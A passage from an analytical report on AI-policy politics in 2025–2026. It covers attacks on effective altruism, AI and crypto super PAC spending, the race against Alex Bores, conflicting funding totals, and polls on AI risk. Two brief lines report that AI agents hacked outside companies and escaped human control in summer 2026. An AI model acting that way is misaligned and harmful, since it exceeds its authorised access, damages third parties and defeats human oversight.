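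Tani reported that critical coverage, especially Politico's, had by then bothered Open Philanthropy, which hired more people with political communications experience and changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Opponents kept attacking EA after the name change.

### The campaign of September 2026

In September 2026, the attacks on EA became something close to government policy. That summer, AI agents had hacked outside companies. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slowing down AI development afterwards (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Amodei was also warning about the risks.

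The administration responded within days. On September 14 Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax", and compared the fear of AI on social media to the investigations into his links with Russia. The Defense Department posted its slogan against effective altruism at about the same time. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, was using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for groups with links to EA that wanted tougher rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called EA's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini). Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military". His accusation came out of a contract dispute in which Anthropic had refused to let the military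 use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and cared more about foreigners, shrimp and future people than about American families. The adviser named Dario Amodei as one of the people who had built the EA network, and called the Amodei family's ties to philanthropy "The Anthropic knot". Among the evidence was Daniela Amodei's marriage to a former head of Open Philanthropy, which Politico had reported three years earlier. The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried but did not connect him with the other complaints.

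The donors' visibility doesn't easily explain the timing of this campaign. Anyone in Washington could have read about Open Philanthropy's grants and the marriages of its people since 2023. By September 2026, the heads of several leading companies were asking for restraint and members of both parties were discussing regulation, which is when attacks should come if the interest view is right. But some of the largest companies were now on the other side of the argument, so a good part of the hostility came from politicians with their own reasons, including the quarrel over military contracts. That fits the interest view less well.

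The donors' existence helps to explain why Trump's allies attacked Amodei rather than Altman or Hassabis, who had called for much the same thing. According to Curi and Caputo's sources, they picked Amodei because his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil. A senior official had earlier advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Anthropic had tried to distance itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Dario Amodei had denied being a member.

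Most of the memo's material would have survived if foundations had given nothing to AI policy. The adviser who wrote it complained about veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds", which some people in EA believe in but Coefficient Giving did not fund in Congress. The Amodeis' friendships would have been the same. The target would have disappeared completely only if the whole safety movement had not existed. Without the grants, the adviser would have lost the "pipeline", the part of the story in which EA money leads to public fear and public fear leads to laws. The remaining charge, that a chief executive has strange friends, is less alarming than the charge that those friends are paying for legislation.

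### Other targets

In 2023, opponents attacked AI ethics researchers as well as EA, although Shah wondered why they had left those researchers alone. Pirate Wires, which accused Dan Hendrycks of a conflict of interest the following year, ran a long article mocking Timnit Gebru after the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March. Its writer treated her and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting AI, as members of one "cottage industry of anti-AI zealotry". Gebru had spent the previous months attacking EA, so the writer was grouping together people who despised each other's ideas. Andreessen did the same in both of his essays. An investor who wanted no restrictions may not have cared whether a researcher was worried about bias or extinction.

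The attacks on ethics researchers rarely relied on donors. Opponents accused them of censorship and political bias, and those accusations were enough once Trump had returned to office. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to avoid buying "woke AI", meaning models with what the administration considered a left-wing slant. The campaign against the Future of Privacy Forum earlier that year did use the group's funding, but it focused on federal grants rather than donations. In each case opponents seem to have chosen the facts, whether about politics or grants, that were most likely to offend the people they wanted to persuade.

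Child-safety groups had much less trouble. Companies criticised the wording of AB 1064 and spent money to defeat it, but they did not accuse its sponsor, Common Sense Media, of serving a hidden interest. When Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he told the officials who would draft a federal replacement to leave child-safety laws in place. Common Sense Media also depends on wealthy donors and foundations, so philanthropic funding alone does not make a group a target.

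This comparison supports both Levine and Shah. As Levine argued, opponents tailor their accusations to the target, and they will find one against almost anybody who gets in their way. Shah was also right that some advocates are much easier to attack than others, and that EA made itself one of the easiest through its small circle of donors, overlapping friendships and interest in shrimp welfare.

### People with nothing to sell

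If the funding story drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out, they should be easiest to recognise among critics without a commercial stake. The record contains several, but few of them joined the industry's side. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted companies to face more rules, and Stretton and Skaggs wanted tighter rules for congressional fellows. Their criticism let opponents of frontier bills point out that academics and ethics watchdogs, not only investors, had called the network a problem.

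Curi and Caputo cited an unnamed Democratic donor to show that dislike of EA was not limited to Trump's supporters. The donor called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and its claims about AI safety "bullshit", but was also a technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company. Trump's officials are a better example of people outside the industry who came to attack the donors. But they already opposed regulation for other reasons, and the funding story gave them a way to explain why so many people disagreed with them.

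Nobody in these documents says they stopped supporting a frontier AI rule after learning who was paying its advocates. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a legislator who changed sides for that reason would probably cite the cost of the bill instead, and a start-up founder would have no reason to write anything down.

The New American, a small hard-right magazine, is the closest example of the story reaching an audience with no stake in AI. Its readers learned about Open Philanthropy's fellows the day after Politico's did. Three years later, the magazine was still suspicious of people with power over technology, but its suspicion had shifted to different people. When Trump called those holding out against AI "the enemy" in October 2026, Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* that technological ambitions do not override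 constitutional rights.

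## The money record: lobbying and election spending

Cryptocurrency investors ran a large election campaign against regulation before AI investors did, and Andreessen Horowitz helped fund both. Donors worried about catastrophic AI risk had no part in the rules that crypto companies were fighting, so the crypto campaign is some evidence of how the same investors respond to regulation when safety philanthropy isn't involved.

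### Crypto's super PAC

Andreessen Horowitz, the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple each gave more than $40 million to Fairshake, a super PAC that started in 2023. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, spent over $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. They spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost her primary. They spent about $40 million defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee and favoured strict rules for crypto. Few of the ads mentioned crypto. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this model, in which an industry builds up a huge fund, punishes candidates who want rules it opposes, and gives to friendly candidates in both parties.

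Leading the Future, the AI group, openly copied Fairshake, the crypto group. Moore (2025) reports in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that it planned the same mixture of super PACs and nonprofits, and candidate scorecards like those of a group that Coinbase had founded. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman since 2023. The other, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican digital firm. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who had worked on Fairshake's campaign before becoming OpenAI's head of global affairs, also helped found Leading the Future.

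Sam Bankman-Fried complicates the comparison because crypto also had an EA donor at the centre of a capture accusation. In 2022 he lobbied for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill that would have put much of the crypto market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Some of his rivals complained that his exchange, FTX, could operate under the bill while decentralised competitors could not. But he was lobbying as the head of a company with an obvious interest in the bill, which stalled when FTX collapsed that November. Fairshake chose its main targets in 2024 for their views on crypto, not for any connection with his philanthropy.

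Crypto companies were still the bigger spenders two years later. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $189 million in political contributions from them by the end of March 2026, and $60 million from large technology and AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz will evidently spend tens of millions of dollars on elections without a safety movement provoking it. But crypto companies had more at stake in 2024, because the Securities and Exchange Commission was suing several of them and no AI developer faced a comparable regulatory threat to its business.

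### Lobbying before and after 2023

Lobbying disclosures go back further than AI super PACs. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles them, counts the organisations that report lobbying the federal government on AI:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations lobbying on AI | 158 | About 450 | About 650 |
| OpenAI's spending | None | $260,000 | $1.76M |
| Anthropic's spending | None | $280,000 | $720,000 |
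| Meta's spending, all subjects | $19M | $19M | $24M |

The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, the year the donors became visible in Washington, but 123 of them had already lobbied on it by the end of March. That was four months after ChatGPT's release, before Altman proposed AI licensing to the Senate, and six months before Politico wrote about the Horizon fellows. Companies had plenty of reasons to lobby Congress that spring, and most had probably never heard of Open Philanthropy.

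These counts measure interest in AI policy rather than opposition to it. A university seeking research money and the lobbyists hired by the Center for AI Safety's political arm count the same as a company trying to block a bill. Companies report their total lobbying spending without breaking it down by subject, so nobody outside Meta knows how much of its $24 million went to AI and how much to privacy or children's safety.

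OpenAI's lobbying spending rose almost sevenfold in 2024, and by 2025 it and Anthropic were each spending about $3 million. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that year and OpenAI did not, so similar lobbying budgets evidently don't imply similar opposition to rules for frontier AI. Election spending is somewhat easier to interpret because a super PAC has to disclose which candidates it supports and opposes.

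### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. It promised to support policies that help AI grow and to oppose candidates who would block them, and warned that China might otherwise take the lead. The same day, Meta announced that it would put tens of millions of dollars into a separate super PAC for California.

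The Senate had voted down the proposed ban on state AI laws eight weeks earlier, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. The safety donors had been in the news for almost two years. If publicity about safety philanthropy had provoked investors into election spending, the 2024 elections would have been the natural time to start, particularly for those already giving to Fairshake. They waited until they had lost a vote in Congress and had seen Fairshake's method succeed. Some of them may have already resented the safety donors and lacked only a method, but if so, resentment alone was not enough to get them started.

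Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave the super PAC about $50 million and the Brockmans gave $25 million, which together is nearly everything it raised. These donors are close to what Olson called a privileged group. Google and Microsoft also stood to gain from weaker rules but were not among the large donors, which looks like the free-riding Olson described.

The view that safety philanthropy provoked industry's opposition predicts that some money would come from people with little at stake in AI, drawn in by the story about a secretive network. The known backers of Leading the Future all had money in AI. The group described its cause as American leadership in AI, and it could raise money from OpenAI shareholders without mentioning anyone's philanthropy.

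### The campaign against Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025, soon after he began running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. *The Influence Machine*, a blog post, cites an analysis on LessWrong that describes the super PAC as trying to ["make an example"](#) of him. Most people on LessWrong wanted Bores to win, so they are not neutral, but that purpose would fit what Fairshake had done to Porter and Brown.

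 *The Influence Machine* adds that, according to the same analysis, advisers in Washington were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions.

According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, while Public First, the main safety network, spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for the two networks is $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan's higher figure may include allied groups. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists two: Dream NYC, funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, and You Can Push Back, Chris Larsen's group. Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's three main donors, so crypto money went to both sides of the argument about AI.

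The attack that Levine cited criticized Bores for his ties to his former employer, Palantir, because of the company's contracts with the immigration agency ICE. Democratic voters in Manhattan were much more likely to be angry about ICE than about a foundation in San Francisco.

The super PACs also tailored their other ads to local voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from the midterms. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah that praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Koltai found that the ads often did not mention AI. Political consultants choose messages they expect to move voters, and they seem to have thought the donor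 story would move few. The story may still have had more effect on officials, journalists and investors, who have other ways to learn about EA.

Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had therefore helped defeat one advocate of AI rules and elect another. The side with more money also lost, so neither network could claim that its spending had decided the result.

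By the time of the primary, Leading the Future supported the weakened RAISE Act, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If the law's cost had been the only reason for its campaign against Bores, the super PAC should have stopped when Hochul signed the weaker version. It may have continued because frightening other legislators was worth more to it than one House seat, which fits the interest view. Its donors may also have simply disliked Bores and the people around him, and their spending would look the same in either case.

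### Who entered elections first

Leading the Future was the first of the AI super PACs. Public First launched months later to counter it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which has an affiliate for each party.

Some of its allies also describe their spending as a response. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto fund and is active in New York's EA community, said he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had frightened most candidates into agreement. In these accounts, industry money provoked safety money, which is the reverse of the target view but also fits Truman's theory of one group disturbing another.

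EA donors had spent on elections earlier, however. In 2022 Bankman-Fried provided most of the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC that supported Democrats in primaries. It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an Oregon candidate who had worked on AI governance and had ties to EA. He lost badly. The super PAC's stated focus was preventing pandemics, and Congress had no frontier AI bill for it to support. A critic could fairly say that EA donors spent on elections three years before Leading the Future did, but not that their spending started the contest over AI rules.

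Most of the safety side's election money is also not philanthropy in the usual sense. US law bars charitable foundations from supporting or opposing candidates, so their grants can't pay for a super PAC's ads, though individuals, companies and advocacy nonprofits can. Curi names Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups, but does not report that it paid for any of the campaigns. Public First could still have existed if foundations had stayed out of AI policy and nothing else had changed, because its largest known donor is Anthropic.

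Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, and Sledge reports that the company barred the money from being spent on elections. Koltai found that by early November the nonprofit had passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers the whole $40 million, other donors supplied at least $24.3 million, and the nonprofit does not have to name them. The condition has limited practical effect, because a group that receives $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

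Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, which depends more on tech workers and teachers' unions than on people worried about extinction. The group and its nonprofit had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Tomorrow Together, which a former Kamala Harris campaign staffer helps lead, announced $4 million in spending that month. Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI. Trackers put them on the safety side, but a union that wants to protect jobs might have opposed AI companies without encouragement from the safety movement.

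### Why the totals differ

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million. Other counts of the same election are less than half as large. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes:

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180M | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, including Anthropic's |
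| Stan | $79M | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| Gage | $72.3M | Super PAC spending to November 6: $27.9M from the industry side, $44.4M from the safety and populist side |
| Sledge | $50.7M | The two main networks' spending in the primaries |
| Curi | $48M | Spending by safety groups and individual donors to mid-October |
| Hashim and Irwin | $28.4M | Leading the Future's network to mid-October |

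The Campaign Legal Center counted money that donors gave, while the others counted money that groups spent. It also treated Anthropic as part of an industry operation, which is reasonable for a study of corporate influence but misleading as a measure of opposition to AI rules. The $180 million figure overstates the money given to fight regulation because it includes at least $40 million from Anthropic, which was funding the side that supported regulation.

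Curi's figure includes gifts from individual researchers, which helps explain why it is higher than Gage's later total for the safety side. Curi does not say who compiled it. Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer and are probably too low for the industry. Her November figure for the industry is $27.9 million, less than the $28.4 million that Transformer's Hashim and Irwin had reported three weeks earlier. Gage also notes that official records showed $3.2 million in support of one Senate candidate, while press reports put the amount at $4.8 million.

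Transformer has ties to safety donors. It belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund, and Transformer's editor, Hashim, once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its totals can be checked against the public filings they come from, but its judgement in October that Leading the Future was in "dire straits" deserves more caution. The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, has a different conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

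Accounts of how much Leading the Future raised also conflict. Koltai gives $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report, gives $75 million from the same donors. The smaller figure fits the other evidence better. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the super PAC's income at more than $50 million by the end of 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Koltai also reports that the super PAC had paid out about $52 million. If it had raised $75 million, about $23 million would be left, close to the roughly $20 million its network still had, whereas $125 million would leave about $73 million. The larger figure may count gifts from the firm and its founders twice.

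Leading the Future claimed in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. That total may include pledges and money raised by nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. At least one pledge, for $25 million, was never paid.

### What the filings leave out

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which has run ads calling for a single national standard. Moore reported in September 2026 that another nonprofit, backed by Andreessen and Brockman, said it had $50 million to campaign for data centres. These groups, like Public First Action, can keep most of their donors secret. Critics who complain about hidden money behind AI safety are partly right, but the same complaint applies to their own side.

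The super PACs name their donors but can obscure what they buy. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center complained that Think Big and American Mission, Leading the Future's Democratic and Republican arms, each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations were registered on the same day, at mail centres. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that more than $30 million eventually went through them. Leading the Future has called its methods legal, and the Federal Election Commission doesn't have enough members to rule on the complaint. So outsiders can't easily find out which consultants or pollsters chose the messages, or whether they tested attacks on EA and rejected them.

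Filings don't record motives. Andreessen's $25 million gift would look the same in a filing whether he was protecting his firm's investments or believed that a cult was trying to stop progress. The best evidence of motive is indirect. Large gifts came from people with large investments, followed defeats in legislatures, and went to a group that used whatever message suited the district. This fits the view that donors were protecting their financial interests, although they may also have acted out of anger.

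### The midterms

As of June 22, Leading the Future had still outspent Public First, by $26.3 million to $18.9 million, according to the unsigned tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). It then spent more cautiously. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in seats where its candidate was almost certain to win.

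The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Candidates backed by Leading the Future also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. Public First's Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who took the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed a total of ten candidates in the general election, all of whom lost.

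These results are weak evidence about whether money for AI safety beats money against it, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the ten were Republicans. Crypto's super PACs also did badly, though no safety network opposed them. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) reports that Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican affiliate, spent $72.5 million in decided general-election races, and only 22% of it went to the winning side. That group spent about as much on the general election as Gage counts for all the AI groups over the whole cycle.

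### The donors who pulled back

Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they never gave the second half. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The public learned of this only at the end of September.

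OpenAI's employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. On June 1 Jason Kwon, who had written OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, showed staff a draft of a blog post on the company's politics (Lovely 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. In July some employees pooled more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

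In October, Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, said that Conway wished he had never given to Leading the Future. Conway is a Democrat and had fallen out with the same investors before. He gave Fairshake $500,000, then broke with it in August 2024 over its $12 million ad purchase against Sherrod Brown. He may object more to the investors' attacks on Democrats than to their views on regulation. Also in October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but this complaint about results does not commit him to supporting any particular law.

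Since the launch, voters had turned against data centres, OpenAI had begun calling for binding national rules that would vary with a model's capabilities, and AI agents had escaped human control during the summer. Supporting a super PAC known for fighting regulation now had more drawbacks and was less likely to work. In the earlier calculation of when a campaign is worthwhile, this means the campaign can remove a smaller share of a bill's chances of passing. So a donor might have stopped giving even if its interests had not changed.

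Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while large sums for AI safety were going into the election and the White House was attacking EA almost daily. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the target view, in which more visible safety money produces more opposition. The summer's incidents and public opinion probably mattered more than the safety money or the White House's attacks, but the growth of safety money at least did not bring the industry's donors back.

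The safety movement may even have reduced industry opposition in Brockman's case. His critics included colleagues at OpenAI, which can't easily replace skilled researchers. Some of those researchers came to AI through the movement, though nobody has counted how many took part in the donors' programmes or how many joined the revolt. Without the movement, Brockman might have faced less pressure and sent the second $25 million.

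Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm employs few AI researchers, and none of them is likely to leave over a donation. Andreessen and Horowitz have not publicly expressed regret. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million and said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and would be back in 2028.

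## Polls and experiments: does naming the funders change minds?

The ads against Alex Bores attacked his ties to Palantir rather than to effective altruism, but the target view could still be right if the donor story persuades other people. Polls show how many people would recognise the donors and what the public thinks of AI rules. Experiments on political ads show how learning who paid for a message can affect people's response to it.

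### Who has heard of effective altruism

Polls that only ask whether people have heard of EA far overestimate how many have. A YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans reported that 22% were familiar with it. The EA Forum post *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* disputed this. In the post's own survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to have heard of EA, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors and charities and has close ties to EA, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of EA. But 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When they asked people to explain EA in their own words, they concluded that 1–2% of adults had some real idea of it, and fewer than 1% on a stricter test. They applied no such test to most of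 the other names on their list, so these figures are probably too high as well:

| Name | US adults who claimed to have heard of it |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| Sam Altman | 18% |
| FTX | 16% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |

More than a year after Politico wrote about Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress, almost no voters recognized the organization's name. Bankman-Fried was five times as well known, which may be why critics kept mentioning him long after his conviction.

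Among the people who really knew of EA, 65–70% liked it and 20–28% did not, but this group was small, at about 112 people (2% of 5,600). People who had heard of FTX gave EA lower ratings than people who had not (4.4 against 5.6 among those who passed the stricter test). The scandal may have put them off, but people who follow financial news could also differ from the rest in other ways.

Everyone else read a few sentences that described EA as a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and mentioned AI as one of its concerns. Of them, 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively. Half of Republicans reacted positively, compared with 67% of Democrats. Opinion had become slightly less favorable since the previous summer, most of all among Republicans, older people and people with less education. But the description was close to how EA's supporters would describe it, and it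 left out billionaires, congressional fellowships and lobbying. People would surely have reacted less favorably to an opponent's description, but we can't tell from this survey how much less.

More people must have heard of EA since September 2026, when the administration began casting its followers as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*). The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, thinks the attacks have not made it unpopular. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's principles support it. That matches the 2025 survey. But people who have learned a movement's principles are more likely than others to be sympathetic to it, and someone who knows only the Pentagon's slogan would not count as familiar with them.

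### Why the polls of September 2026 can't measure the attacks

Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have *grown*" since the administration began its campaign, which would mean the attacks had failed or even backfired. The Politico poll Forlini cited can't support that conclusion. It found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15. (The firm is based in London and is not the American political network of the same name.) Trump made his "hoax" remark on September 14, and Scribner reported on September 15 that EA had become a target that week. Some respondents therefore answered before the attacks started, and few of the rest had time to hear much about them.

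A single poll can't show growth either, and earlier polls used different questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported how many voters thought extinction was likely. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, asked about harm from AI developed without proper safeguards, and that condition encourages a worried answer. Two weeks after the Politico poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported how many people were concerned, but people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely.

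| Poll | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025 | US adults | Half thought significant harm to humanity very likely without safeguards |
| Jain | May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought extinction because of AI likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 13 to 15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate |
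| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | 38% were very concerned about a threat to human survival and 35% somewhat concerned |

The June figure of 27% and the September figure of 63% don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because the two polls asked different questions of different populations. The September figure also includes people who said "moderate", and falls to 37% without them. YouGov once redesigned its own question about AI ending humanity for similar reasons. It began asking first how likely this was, listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if people had not called it impossible.

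The public was uneasy about AI long before the White House attacked EA. The best comparison comes from a question that Quinnipiac University asked in both March and September. In September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. The March survey also found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). A year earlier, Americans thought business and government were not doing enough about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025).

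Even the repeated question can't isolate the effect of the attacks, because the summer's AI incidents and the chief executives' warnings also came between March and September. Those could have increased concern while the attacks reduced it by the same amount. The attacks could themselves have raised concern as well as lowered it, because an official who denounces people for predicting an AI catastrophe tells the audience that some people predict one.

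An effect could also be too small for a poll to detect. The Politico poll has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, so a change between two such polls has to be about 3 points before it can be distinguished from chance. If one adult in ten heard the attacks on EA, and support for regulation in that group fell by 10 points, national support would fall by only one point. Polls can rule out a collapse in support for AI rules but could miss a real effect on the minority who follow politics closely.

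### What voters want, and how much they care

Support for regulation was high after the attacks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% of Americans wanted to make AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same survey, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. By October, two in three disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026).

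The wording of these questions favors regulation a little. "Independent safety standards" sounds good to almost everyone, and opponents of a real bill would talk about jobs, China and cost. Still, they would have to change a lot of minds to turn 86% into a minority, and a story about donors few people have heard of seems unlikely to do that.

By Olson's logic, the industry may be able to win without changing voters' minds, because a legislator who votes against a popular AI rule will lose few votes over it. In the poll Jain described, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI might well drive humanity extinct and still didn't put it in their top two.

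The Politico poll did test one accusation about motives. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make their products seem more powerful. But this suspicion was of company leaders, who have something to sell, and did not depend on donors. Distrust of company leaders also doesn't necessarily make people oppose regulation. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and most of those people must have been among the 86% who wanted standards.

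Party differences are the best reason to think that messages from politicians matter. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives may have resisted a trend that affected everyone else because politicians they trusted dismissed the danger. Or liberals may have grown more worried because they distrusted a president who was promoting AI. With results from only two dates, we can't tell when the gap opened, so we can't connect it with anything said about EA.

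The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the Politico poll a few days earlier, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Among Trump's voters, 44% chose pausing AI development. His supporters had not simply adopted his hoax theory, at least in the week he announced it.

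### Experiments that name the donors

To test the donor story directly, researchers could show everyone the same argument for a frontier AI rule and tell some of them, chosen at random, that a group funded by Moskovitz wrote it. Because of the random assignment, any difference in support would be due to the information about funding. Telling a third group that a trade union had paid for the argument would show whether foundation money hurts a message more than other money does.

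Political scientists have run experiments much like this on campaign ads. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack ad from an independent group and told some of them about the group's donors. Those people supported the attacked candidate more, which suggests they discounted the ad once they knew whose interests were behind it. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attack ads from unknown groups worked better than ads from candidates, but disclosing the groups' donors removed that advantage.

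These results make the target view more plausible, because they show that naming the funders can weaken an otherwise unchanged message. The safety movement has many small, unfamiliar organisations, like the unknown groups in the second experiment. But the participants were judging candidates they had just seen attacked, with little other information. People arguing about a bill also hear from professors, companies and their own party. The participants also learned about the donors from researchers, while the public usually learns about safety donors from an opponent with reasons to exaggerate.

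Disclosure should hurt industry groups as well. If people discount a message when they learn who paid for it, an ad from Leading the Future should lose support when viewers learn that OpenAI's president was a main donor. Americans have little trust in AI executives, and few have heard of Open Philanthropy, so the industry probably has more to lose from a debate about funders. That may be another reason Leading the Future's ads discussed ICE and MAGA instead.

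*Astroturfing Global Warming* (Cho, Martens, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reports a third experiment, in which students read websites about climate change. Some sites imitated those of real grassroots groups, and others imitated those of "astroturf" groups, which pose as citizens' movements while serving corporations. Students who read the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming. The study shows that a message made for hidden interests can influence people, which is what critics fear about safety philanthropy. But the two kinds of site also made different arguments, so the difference in their effects is mostly evidence about the arguments.

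None of these designs can show whether firms would have lobbied without the donor story. But an experiment could measure how much more persuasive the story makes a campaign, which had to be assumed in the earlier calculation. The experiment would have to test the people who decide whether bills pass, who are mostly not ordinary voters.

### Legislators, staff and investors

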